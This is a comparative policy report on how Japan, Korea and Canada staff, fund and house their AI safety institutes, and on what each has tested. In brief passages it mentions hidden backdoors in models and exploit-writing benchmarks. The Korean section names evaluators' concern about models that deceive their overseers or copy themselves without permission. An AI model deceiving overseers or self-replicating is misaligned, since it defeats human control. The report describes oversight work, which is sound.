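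In March 2026 the institute reported about 30 staff, including part-timers. In April the government's figure was 31, including people with posts at IPA and RIKEN. Neither figure is in full-time equivalents, which would be lower. The secretariat then had six teams. Only the technology team had "technical verification" among its tasks, alongside surveys, guides and international coordination, so the number of people free to test models must have been very small. By July the slides showed only three teams, for planning, security, and evaluation and research, so the institute seems to have reorganised around testing.

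### Two official explanations for its weakness

The *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025*, which the Japan AI Safety Institute published on 31 March 2026, gives the most direct official evidence of the arrangement's drawbacks. The institute describes a shortage of AI specialists in Japan and abroad, and says that limits on civil servants' pay and conditions make it worse. It also calls itself a "virtual organization". Its partners have different information-management policies and computer systems, and its governance has several layers, "making it difficult to respond flexibly and promptly".

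Few public bodies criticise their own structure so openly, which makes the statement more credible. But it is brief, and the institute gives no example of a test that came late or a recruit who turned it down. Limits on pay come with a public-sector host. The conflicting information rules arise because five organisations and 12 ministries are involved, and an institute inside a single agency with no partners would not have that problem. The slowness the institute describes is therefore mostly evidence against spreading the work across many bodies, and only partly against placing an institute inside an existing agency.

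A week later the government assessed the institute more harshly and gave a different explanation. The last slide of the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening the institute, states that it could not build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations by itself. Japan's national laboratories knew a good deal about AI safety, but the institute had not managed to direct them and only used what they produced. It did not check models for hidden backdoors or deliberate malfunctions, which matter for national security. The Cabinet Office blamed a lack of people and money, and concluded that the institute had produced only guides for companies.

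The Cabinet Office has an interest here because it leads the council, one of the layers the institute complained about, and was arguing for a larger budget. But its explanation is plausible. The supplementary budget for fiscal year 2024 gave the institute ¥380 million, or about $2.5 million at the rate used in the slides, and few institutes could have tested frontier models on that sum, wherever in government they were placed.

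Comments that the Cabinet Office collected in March 2026, during talks with ministries and partner laboratories, lend some support to the institute's version. One was a request for a regular forum where the partners could speak frankly. Another was a worry that there was no place to discuss Japan's position in international talks. The existing council, steering committee and working groups apparently did not provide a good place for either discussion.

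### Guides, standards and a contracted tool

The institute has produced a lot for its size. Its guide to evaluating AI safety lists what a company should check in an AI system. The second edition of its red-teaming guide, from March 2025, includes a worked example on a system that looks up documents before answering, with the attack scenarios and final report attached. Later publications cover data quality, incidents involving AI, and the job of a chief AI officer. The institute and METI also run the study group that updates Japan's AI guidelines for business.

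Members of the institute's standards team serve as secretaries for the Japanese side of the international committee on AI standards and for two of its working groups. They also chaired the committees that drafted two Japanese AI standards, and each committee met six times. ISO/IEC 42007, an international standard in development, will set out how to check whether an AI system meets requirements, so it may eventually influence what evaluators test.

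In September 2025 the institute released an open-source evaluation tool with test data, so that companies could apply the guides without writing their own test questions. About ten companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements. The Cabinet Office reports that the institute paid NEC and other companies to develop a tool of this kind, which automatically checks for harmful answers, and published it under its own name. The institute has also supplied other countries with a dataset that NII made. Buying a tool makes sense for a small team, but it shows less about technical capacity than building one, because the engineers who know the software best work for the contractor.

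The institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025 and another with OpenAI in May 2026. The main points of the Anthropic memorandum are sharing information on evaluations, developing tools and benchmarks, and exchanging views on where AI is heading. They do not include pre-release access to models. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office still listed the evaluation of partner companies' new products as future work, and the March status report also listed "in-house capabilities for AI evaluation" as future work.

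### The tests of October 2026

Six months later the institute was running its own tests. On 2 October it compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that the US centre had also assessed, with two of Anthropic's Claude models. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. The institute concluded that the ability to write advanced attack code had spread only to a limited extent among open-weight models. But Z.ai had released a successor, GLM-5.3, in August, and others were reporting that it was much better at attacks, so the institute repeated the test on the new model and published the results on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a detailed news report, describes both rounds.

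The staff used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model writes attack code and submits it to a scoring tool, which runs it and measures how much control it gains. A score of 16, the maximum, means the attacker can make V8 run any code they choose. Each model had one attempt at each task and up to 300 exchanges to complete it.

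In the first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, far below the older GLM-5.2's 2.80. The staff found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so any working code it wrote for those tasks earned no points. They changed three settings in the software that connects the model to the test, including whether the model had access to its earlier reasoning, and ran both Chinese models again. GLM-5.3 then averaged 8.34 points, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8. It reached the highest level of control in eight tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 in one, and GLM-5.2 in none.

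This episode is better evidence of the team's skill than a first run without problems would have been, because a less careful team might have reported that the new model was harmless. The corrected score is also close to Z.ai's own figure of about 8.7 and to the US centre's 9.8, which came from the best of three attempts at each task. But the Japanese team changed all three settings at once, so it could not tell which one had caused the problem.

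The tests are also limited evidence about the models, because V8 ran alone, without the other defences of a real browser, and the models may have seen the flaws and their solutions during training. They show that the institute can run and interpret a demanding test, but not that it can design one, since Z.ai and the US centre had results on the same benchmark. They also don't show that developers give the institute early access, since all the models were already public.

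The institute estimated the usage fees for running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks at $679, which it could have afforded even in the year its budget was smallest. For a test of this size, at least, it must have lacked people who could run the test and notice a false result. The two publications came four weeks apart, which also suggests that the secretariat can work quickly when it uses public models and an existing benchmark, and so needs little from its partners.

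Some of Japan's testing ability is growing outside the secretariat. In October NICT, the software company Preferred Networks and the cloud provider Sakura Internet announced plans to launch a platform that continually tests AI models with borderline questions. NICT is developing the platform, and the three organisations hope to have it running in the next fiscal year, according to 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026). The institute may be able to use the platform under its partnership agreement, but the engineers will work for NICT and the two companies.

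### From 30 staff to 60, 100 or 200

Japan's first AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted on 23 December 2025, called for the institute to roughly double its staff immediately. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* described the draft plan. On 19 December the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had set a much higher goal of 200 people, to match Britain, and told two ministers to gather them from every ministry, industry and universities.

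The supplementary budget for fiscal year 2025 included ¥8.8 billion to strengthen the institute, 23 times the previous year's supplement and roughly $59 million at the same exchange rate. That is several times what the US centre receives in a year, but the two sums are hard to compare because a supplementary budget doesn't guarantee the same funding the next year, and part of this money pays AIST for research on the safety of robots that work alongside people.

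Finding staff was slower. From mid-February 2026 officials asked ministries to lend the institute about 13 people for one or two years each. Five were to work on guidelines, data quality and certification, three on running the organisation, three on AI security and national security, one on international liaison, and one on a survey of how people use AI. None of these posts had model testing as its main task. The institute was recruiting researchers and engineers separately, under the pay limits it had complained about. The April roadmap set a target of 60 staff in fiscal year 2026 and 100 by fiscal year 2028, so the plan would end before the institute reached Takaichi's figure of 200.

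The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), dated 14 July, says the government had already strengthened the institute. It orders a further "fundamental" strengthening, with more technical recruits and "proactive evaluation" of highly capable frontier models that might threaten national security, but sets no new staffing target. There seems to be no official headcount after April's figure of 31, so it is unclear whether the institute had doubled in size by the end of 2026, though the October tests show that its ability had grown.

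### The case for the design

As with NIST, the clearest benefit of using an existing agency was a quick launch. The institute could represent Japan at international meetings from early 2024, and it has since helped to lead joint tests with its counterparts abroad. But a host agency can help an institute open much more easily than it can help it produce tests. Opening the institute took eight weeks, while publishing the October tests took more than two and a half years.

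The institute's reach across ministries is a more lasting advantage. The Japan AI Safety Institute argues that being part of a government agency lets it promote national policy on AI safety directly. Under the July plan, the institute is to collect information on how well AI models can attack computers, and ministries are to set up ways to use evaluation results in their own rules and operations. A separate laboratory might produce better results that no ministry used. So far the institute has found it harder to get staff from ministries than to get their attention. The search for 13 secondees started only after an instruction from the prime minister.

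The institute's standards work may depend most on its current design as a secretariat inside IPA. Standards take years to write, and the people who write them need to know the committees, industries and existing rules. AIST and IPA have such people, and more than 30 organisations have joined the institute's working groups on subjects such as healthcare and robotics. A new unit staffed mainly by machine-learning engineers would have struggled with this work in its first two years.

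The reform proposals would keep IPA as the host but loosen its rules. In December 2025 a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party asked the government to let the institute pay specialists more than civil servants earn, much as Britain does through allowances. It also wanted the Cabinet Office to jointly supervise the institute's work and share the cost with METI through a stable yearly grant. The Cabinet Office noted in April that joint supervision would require a change in the law. These changes would give the institute steadier funding and make it answer to a third government body, in addition to METI and the Digital Agency.

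## Korea's institute inside the public research laboratory ETRI

Korea also put its institute inside an existing public body, but chose a research laboratory, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). ETRI is government-funded and based in Daejeon. It develops communications and computing technology, licenses it to companies and trains its own AI models. In May 2024, at the time of the AI Seoul Summit, the science minister announced that an AI safety institute would open there, according to Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). The institute opened on 27 November 2024.

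A laboratory can offer a new institute several things that an administrative agency such as Japan's IPA can't. It already employs AI researchers and can lend some of them immediately. It has experience recruiting scientists, and the Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Career* directs applicants to ETRI's hiring page. It also regularly runs government research projects, so it has the accountants and equipment for them. ETRI lists the institute among its units, next to two AI research laboratories and the divisions for planning, administration and commercialising technology. The drawback is that a laboratory with its own AI models has an interest in how they score.

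### Three divisions in Pangyo

The institute works from the fourth floor of a research centre in Pangyo, a technology district near Seoul and far from ETRI's headquarters. The original plan, reported in Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*, gave it three divisions, for policy, evaluation and technology. Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* shows the same division of work under slightly different names. The policy section cooperates with institutes abroad and studies AI risks to national security. The evaluation section defines risks, then builds and runs the tests. The third section does basic research. Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* lists the kinds of model that most concern the evaluators, such as those that could deceive their overseers, copy themselves without permission, or help someone make a chemical or biological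 weapon.

The first director, Kim Myung-joo, came from outside ETRI, having been a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University. On opening day, Kim told reporters that the institute would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency", according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*.

That day, 24 companies, universities and research bodies also signed an agreement to form an AI safety consortium around the institute. The members plan to work together on safety frameworks, policy research and technical problems, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. The consortium gives the institute contacts and advice. Because the agreement is a memorandum of understanding, the members' researchers still work for their own employers and don't count towards the institute's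 technical capacity.

### From eight people to a target of thirty

| Date | Staff | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 10 from ETRI, plus secondees from elsewhere | Plan for the opening |
| November 2024 | 8 from ETRI | Reported at the opening |
| January 2025 | 18 | Planned |
| 2025 onwards | About 30 | Target |
| September 2026 | 7 in the evaluation office, 6 of them technical | Data given to parliament |

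The institute's small staff drew criticism as soon as it opened. Asia Business Daily blamed the shortage on the institute's status as an ETRI affiliate, without explaining how the affiliation had caused it, and doubted that the institute had enough people for international cooperation or thorough safety work. The newspaper contrasted the institute with its British counterpart, which then had about 130 staff and reportedly paid up to 200 million won (roughly $140,000) a year.

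In June 2024, five months before the institute opened, ETRI's president, Bang Seung-chan, said that newly relaxed government rules for public research institutes would let ETRI attract the best scholars as director. According to Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*, an institute could now decide for itself to spend the royalties from its technology on pay, which in effect removed the salary cap for researchers. ETRI stood to gain more than any other institute because it had earned 101.2 billion won (about $70 million) in royalties over three years. Bang could therefore offer a director more than his own salary. He named Ha Jung-woo, who led AI research at the internet company Naver's cloud business, as a candidate, but Ha did not become director.

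The reform made it easier to pay a few senior people well, much as allowances do in Britain. It did less to help the institute grow, because its best salaries depend on ETRI's royalties, which vary from year to year. The institute also has to compete for that money with ETRI's other laboratories, which earned most of the royalties and have their own researchers to pay.

The 2026 staffing figures come from data that the science ministry and the institute gave to Lee Jeong-heon, a member of parliament from the ruling Democratic Party. *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026), an article on the news site ZDNet Korea, reported that the evaluation office had seven people, six of whom tested models while the other worked on law and standards. It is unclear whether the institute as a whole had reached the planned 30. Even with 30 people, evaluation would have had perhaps ten, because the government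 planned to spread them over three divisions. The testing team's small size is therefore partly a result of the government's plan and not ETRI's fault.

### Money and machines

The institute's budget for 2026 is 8.9 billion won, or about $6 million. Lee Jeong-heon's office put the British institute's budget at about 121.6 billion won, nearly 14 times as much, and the American institute's at 23.2 billion won. The comparisons are rough, since the American figure is well above the $10 million that Congress appropriated, but the gap with Britain is far too large to be explained by accounting errors.

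Money would limit the institute under any host. If it filled 30 posts at the 200 million won that the British institute reportedly paid its best staff, salaries would take 6 billion won a year, leaving less than 3 billion for computing, contractors, travel and everything else.

The institute has five servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run large AI models, and rents two of the servers from a private cloud company. Lee Jeong-heon's office argued that this was too little to thoroughly test models with trillions of parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. ETRI, the institute's host, was also short of GPUs, since it relied on those of another public body, the National IT Industry Promotion Agency, for its own largest model.

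The plans for 2027 suggest that safety will stay a small part of the science ministry's AI spending. 박 (2026) reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* that the ministry intended to spend over 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure, and less than 30 billion won on safety and trust, which has to cover more than the institute.

### What the institute has tested

Between January 2025 and April 2026 the institute evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models. In May 2026 it published a list of the models and the categories of test, but no scores (이, 2026, *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*). The institute averaged one model every 11 or 12 days. A team of about six could keep up that pace only if most of its tests were automated, since full red teaming of a single model takes weeks.

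The first result to name a model came out in December 2025. The institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards and certification body, had used Korean evaluation tools to compare Kanana Essence 1.5, made by the Korean internet company Kakao, with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3. The science ministry reported that Kanana had scored higher on various safety benchmarks, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). The comparison favors Kanana because both foreign models dated from mid-2024. The testers may have picked them for their similar size, but the result provides little evidence of how Kanana compares with newer competitors.

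In June 2026, the institute published its first report with detailed figures, on a joint test with Singapore of whether AI agents leak private data. It withheld the models' names. Kim then promised to publish nearly everything in future unless the company concerned refused.

Few figures are public for the institute's other work. In a November 2026 interview (김, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*), Kim said that the institute had carried out the safety evaluation for the government's project to develop Korean foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses) and had helped check AI systems before Kakao and the National Assembly deployed them. A month earlier, 정 (2026) visited the Pangyo site for *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*. Staff there test recent models for cyber and national security risks and for how agents behave when acting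 on their own.

The best sign that the team also develops methods is the research that the Korea AI Safety Institute presented at a four-day meeting with American officials and scientists in January 2026. The research covered testing agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and automatically writing test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This work is closer to the British institute's than a list of benchmark scores would suggest, but outsiders can't judge its quality without published results.

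Kim's best argument for testing in Korea is that a model can give safe answers in English and unsafe ones in Korean. Foreign institutes have little reason to look for such failures. The Korean institute has built Korean-language test data, which it will use in joint evaluations with OpenAI under an agreement signed in June 2026.

ETRI also helps write international standards for AI testing. One of these, ISO/IEC 42119-8, covers the quality and safety of systems that generate text, including how to run benchmark tests on them. ETRI credits one of its principal researchers, Jeon Jong-hong, with first proposing an international standard in this field. While the staff of Japan's institute do much of that country's standards work, in Korea ETRI does a good deal of it separately from the institute and would have continued without it.

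### No access before release

None of the 42 evaluations took place before the model's release. The science ministry confirmed this to Money Today's *[Exclusive] Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026), which added that Korea had no legal or institutional channel for receiving models early. The ministry argued in its defense that governments rarely publish evaluations of commercial models, and it counted only two British examples, both joint projects with the United States. That count is too low, because the same article describes a British test of an unreleased OpenAI model on a simulated company network, with published results.

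The lack of a law can't be the whole explanation, because Britain has no such law either and relies on voluntary agreements. Korea now has them too. The ministry signed one with Google DeepMind in April 2026 and one with Anthropic on 18 June, and the institute itself signed one with OpenAI on 17 June. They cover evaluation methods, red teaming of agents, Korean-language tests and information about cyber threats. Five months later, Kim still named access to models as a problem to solve, and said companies don't grant it just because evaluators want it. Kim proposed combining better testing skills with diplomacy and new rules.

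The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis for analysing safety risks and cooperating with other bodies, which were already its tasks. The act does not let it license models or stop their release. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report from the American technology think tank ITIF, proposed amending Article 12, which covers the institute, to authorise tests of AI systems already in use. The institute was testing released models before the act came into force, so explicit authority would probably matter more for investigating incidents and getting information from unwilling companies.

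Kim's latest plans would give the institute more work. It has asked the government for a shielded test facility, cut off from outside networks, that Korean companies could share. It hopes to open a website in early 2027 where the public can report harm from AI, and since 12 November 80 volunteers have been sending it examples of errors and risks. The facility would add technical capacity. The reports may lead to better tests, but staff will need time to verify them, and the evaluation office had six technical people in September. Kim accepts that the institute can't do every evaluation and wants specialist companies to take over fields such as dangerous chemistry or addiction among teenagers.

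### Building models and testing them

In August 2025 ETRI began work on a Korean foundation model as part of a consortium led by NC AI, an affiliate of a games company. The science ministry had picked the consortium as one of five teams in its national project, and ETRI was the only government-funded research institute involved. By December the laboratory was training a model with 100 billion parameters. It also develops a family of smaller Korean language models called Eagle.

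The institute carried out the safety evaluation for this same national project, but Kim did not say which teams' models it had tested. If it tested NC AI's model, ETRI employees assessed a model that ETRI had helped to build. The overlap was probably short, since the ministry eliminated NC AI's team in the first round in January 2026. But ETRI still develops models, and the problem would return if the institute had to test one.

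There is no evidence that anyone at ETRI has tried to change a result, and the institute's outside director and its distance from Daejeon offer some protection. Staffing creates a subtler and harder problem. The institute opened with staff on loan from ETRI, and a researcher who expects to return to one of ETRI's AI laboratories has a reason to judge that laboratory's work leniently. A foreign developer might also hesitate to show an unreleased model to part of an organisation that trains its own, though nothing public suggests this is why the institute lacks early access.

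Placing the institute inside ETRI helps its evaluators ask better questions, because they have colleagues who have trained large models. People who have trained a model know where its data came from, how its developers taught it to refuse requests, and what they skipped when time ran short. ETRI could keep this benefit and limit the conflict of interest by having its experts advise on methods while an outside body, such as Singapore's institute, tests any model ETRI had a part in.

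There is little evidence of outside pressure on the institute, and what exists concerns publication and involves the ministry more than the laboratory. According to 이, people in the industry believed that the institute had kept its scores private partly because they would reveal how far Korean models, including those in the ministry's project, lagged behind foreign ones. This opinion is unattributed, but it fits the institute's publication record. Of 42 evaluations, the institute published only one with full names, and that one showed a Korean model ahead.

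The ministry's interest in Korean models is also growing. Financial News' *Government to Invest KRW 4.7 Trillion in Developing 'Global Frontier AI'* (2026) reported a plan to spend KRW 4.7 trillion, more than 500 times the institute's 2026 budget, on a Korean model to match the world's best. Moving the institute out of ETRI would not change this interest if the same ministry kept funding it.

Lee Jeong-heon, an MP, wants to amend the AI Basic Act to make the institute legally independent, with its own budget and control over its appointments. Lee argues that being inside ETRI limits the institute's hiring and independence. Control over appointments would remove ETRI from hiring, but it would also leave evaluators with no laboratory to return to. It would not bring in more money, and independence from the ministry would depend on who set the budget. An easier first step would be to publish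 the scores of every model in the national project by name. Under Kim's promise of June 2026, the developer can refuse publication, but the ministry funds the project and could make publication a condition of the funding.

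## Canada's institute as a government office that funds outside research

Canada's institute pays other organisations to do most of its research. It opened on 12 November 2024 as an office inside the industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). The office oversees the research agenda and deals with institutes abroad, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Canada already had Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, three of the founders of modern AI. It also had three national AI institutes the government set up under its 2017 AI strategy: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto.

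These people and laboratories are part of the nation's research capacity, which includes everyone in the country who could study AI safety, whoever employs them. State capacity is narrower, covering only the work that a government can direct people to do in confidence and by a deadline. Canada has much more research capacity than state capacity, and its institute relies on grants to connect the two.

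### Two streams of research

The larger stream goes through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that already ran much of the national AI strategy. Researchers propose their own projects, and CIFAR chooses among them. Two professors, Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot, direct the programme with help from a research council drawn mostly from the three national institutes and the National Research Council.

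The National Research Council (NRC), the federal government's main laboratory organisation, runs the other stream. Its scientists carry out government-directed projects on priorities such as cybersecurity and national security, according to the launch announcement, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024). The ministry has a memorandum of understanding with the NRC and a contribution agreement (a grant contract) with CIFAR.

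The ministry can therefore give the NRC an urgent task, much as India's central office can with its partners, but it can't simply redirect a professor who holds a CIFAR grant.

### C$50 million over five years

The institute's first budget was C$50 million over five years, including C$27 million for CIFAR. This averages C$10 million a year for the institute as a whole and C$5.4 million for CIFAR. According to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026), the programme awarded C$2.4 million in its first year to 12 projects involving more than 55 experts. That is 44% of CIFAR's average annual share and 24% of the institute's average annual budget.

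Grant programmes usually start slowly because they have to find reviewers, invite proposals and judge them before they can pay anyone. CIFAR's research council was complete in February 2025, and the first proposals were due at the end of that month. The winners were announced in June, seven months after the launch, and the larger projects followed in November.

*Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) gives the size of the first two kinds of grant. Canadian projects in the Alignment Project, the British-led grant scheme, received a third kind in February 2026.

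| Grant | Projects | Size of each |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst grants | 10 | Typically C$100,000 for up to a year |
| Solution Networks | 2 | Up to C$700,000 over two or three years |
| Alignment Project | 4 | C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year |

Ten Catalyst grants of typical size and two networks funded at the maximum come to exactly C$2.4 million, so the first year's total probably includes money that the networks will receive in later years. Actual spending was even lower. The total may also leave out CIFAR's support for the national institutes.

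CIFAR has since committed funding faster. It committed C$1 million to the Alignment Project grants, and in March 2026 it announced over C$1 million more for research on the social and technical problems of AI safety. That brought the total to about C$4.4 million some 16 months after the launch, roughly 60% of what CIFAR would have committed by then at an even rate.

### What the grants pay for

The first ten Catalyst projects included a tool to detect foreign interference, ways to stop models memorising private information from their training data, and methods for aligning AI with human values, according to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*. Others dealt with AI-assisted coding, agents that act with little human help, and autonomous chemistry laboratories. One of the two Solution Networks works on fake evidence in the courts, and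 the other on bias in AI models against speakers of some dialects.

Much of this research is useful, but little of it would help an official decide whether a new frontier model is dangerous. The programme's directors chose this emphasis. They said at a webinar in early 2025 that they would start with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes and privacy, and leave the longer-term threat to human survival for later.

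The Alignment Project grants are closer to the work of a testing institute. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes all four. Bei Jiang, a researcher at Amii, is adapting statistical tools to estimate how often a model fails when failures are extremely rare. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million prompts, a tester who sends 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing one, yet a model with millions of users will produce such answers every day. Linglong Kong, also at Amii, is studying whether further training can reliably correct a model that starts to misbehave after release. Of the other two projects, one uses game theory to look for safety guarantees when several AI agents work together, and the other uses simulated particle-physics data to study how models learn.

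CIFAR's money also helps the three national institutes hire staff scientists for safety research, as Hemmadi (2024) reported in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute*. This may help testing more than the small grants do, because a staff scientist can build software and maintain it for longer than a one-year project would last. Vector has assessed the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models. Mila has opened an AI Safety Studio, which works on safeguards for companion chatbots.

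### The government's own staff and tests

The government does not seem to have published the number of technical staff it employs at the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. The institute's website mentions "in-house expertise" without giving a number. The budget sets a rough upper limit. After CIFAR's share, C$23 million remained for the ISED office and the NRC projects together, or C$4.6 million a year. If a specialist costs C$200,000 a year with benefits, that would pay for 23 people and leave nothing for computing. The number of people who test models is probably much lower, because the office also handles policy and diplomacy.

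The fullest official account of their work is Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing to help the minister answer questions in parliament. By late 2025 the directed stream had started 13 projects, on subjects including deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous agents, and benchmarks for AI models. The note gives no scores or model names. Canada also took part in joint tests with other countries, contributing work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, which many Canadians speak and a developer's own safety team might neglect.

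At the launch, a senior official told Hemmadi that Ottawa had not decided whether to try to test models before release. The institute later signed a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian developer, to cooperate on safety research and testing. There is still no public sign that the institute has tested an unreleased model. Its first blog post, in July 2026, was about what evaluators should report with their results. At that point, it had not published a substantial evaluation of its own.

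### From grants to state capacity

The case for the Canadian design depends on Canada having leading AI researchers, grants moving them into safety work, and the government being able to call on them when it needs them.

There is good evidence that Canada has strong AI researchers. Mark Schaan, a senior ISED official, told senators that three of the world's most cited AI academics are Canadian (Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology, *Evidence*, 2026). Some researchers also have experience testing models at frontier AI companies. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto spent 18 months at Anthropic leading a team that evaluated alignment (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group*). Canada is weaker in computing. Schaan admitted that it lags behind many other G7 countries in public supercomputers, and Papernot said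 in 2025 that a C$2 billion federal computing plan was "really just keeping us afloat".

The second premise, that grants change what researchers work on, is harder to establish. A grant of C$100,000 might pay a junior researcher for a year, but it won't persuade a professor to abandon an established line of work. Some of the money supports research that would have gone ahead anyway, and CIFAR said at the start that the programme would further work Canadian experts had already begun. But the grants have attracted at least some newcomers, such as Yonatan Kahn, who runs the particle-physics project and is applying methods from another science. Nobody has published a comparison of recipients' work before and after their grants, which would be the obvious way to measure the effect.

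The third premise is the weakest and matters most to a government. Suppose a developer offered Canada four days with an unreleased model, the time the British institute had with GPT-6.2 Astra. Officials would first need testers with security clearance, especially if the test drew on secret knowledge about weapons or foreign hackers. CIFAR's projects rely on professors and students, most of whom have no reason to hold a clearance, and getting one can take months. The programme's results are also meant to be public and generally open source, so its researchers have had little need to work in secret.

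The testers would then need secure computers, and a university machine shared by hundreds of people would not be secure enough. They would also need a contract with the developer covering confidentiality, publication and leaks. The government could sign one for its own staff, but a professor's university might want to negotiate its own terms. Several of the best-qualified academics have worked for or advised AI companies, so someone would have to check for conflicts of interest. CIFAR took more than three months just to get from the proposal deadline to the first awards.

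ISED could remove these obstacles by clearing a reserve group of academics in advance, paying them a retainer, reserving secure machines and signing standing agreements with developers. The NRC is a more natural place to start because its scientists already work for the government. But these steps would build state capacity directly, and a larger grant budget would not replace them.

### Two requests in 2026

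In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had earlier banned her from ChatGPT over worrying conversations but had not told the police. After this became known, Evan Solomon, the AI minister, asked the institute's experts to assess the company's new safety protocols, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

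In April Solomon said that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was writing a report (iNFOnews, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*). Later that month he said the institute was still working with OpenAI to obtain access (Narcity, *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*). The institute's experts could respond to an urgent request, but they had to wait for the company to provide access. They were also reviewing the company's procedures, which takes far less equipment than testing a model.

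The other event involved Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. In June 2026 the company increased the number of approved organisations from about 50 to about 200. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* reported that Canada's access went through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's signals intelligence agency. The centre already has secure systems and staff with security clearances.

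Anthropic was offering the model to defenders who wanted to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. A cyber agency was the obvious recipient, so the choice doesn't prove that the institute was unable to handle the model. However, Britain's institute had tested the same model by April. In Canada, the expertise for such a test is split among an intelligence agency, a federal laboratory and universities, and it isn't clear who would bring them together at short notice.

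### The reply: a field and a pool of recruits

Defenders of the grants can answer that a programme in its second year should not be held to an emergency test. CIFAR's yearly share would pay for about 27 specialists at C$200,000 each, but a new government office might have struggled to find them. Régis wants the programme to train students who will later lead the field. In *Initial takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute launch*, Da Mota and Cass-Beggs saw an opportunity for Canada to lead in several areas, from verification methods to governance, which is more than a small testing team could cover.

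Japan's experience supports this reply, because its government found money for its institute before it found the staff. A country that trains safety researchers first should find it easier to expand an institute later.

But the government can recruit from this pool only if it has jobs to offer. Without them, the best graduates will go to AI companies, many of them in the United States, and Canadian taxpayers will have helped pay to train those companies' staff. Duvenaud's return to Toronto shows that people do come back, though he went to a university, not a government post. The short grants add to the problem, because a student who finishes a one-year project needs somewhere to go next.

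### More money under the 2026 strategy

Canada's new AI strategy, launched on 4 June 2026, gives the institute another C$50 million. Solomon told MPs that this doubles its budget, according to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026). Raquel Dancho, a Conservative MP, pointed out that the new money was only about 2% of the strategy's C$2.3 billion.

*Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, lists three uses for the money: tracking new risks, technical research and "transparent evaluations of AI models". The evaluations could change the institute's design. If the ministry hires its own evaluators, Canada will move towards a hosted institute, but if most of the money goes to CIFAR again, Canada will keep its current design on a larger scale. The strategy doesn't specify how the money will be split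 or how many years it has to last, so the yearly budget may not double.

Other parts of the strategy mainly expand Canada's research capacity. They include about 70 more Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which are funded research positions (Swensrude, 2026, *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*). A new public supercomputer is due by 2031, too late to help with any model now in development.

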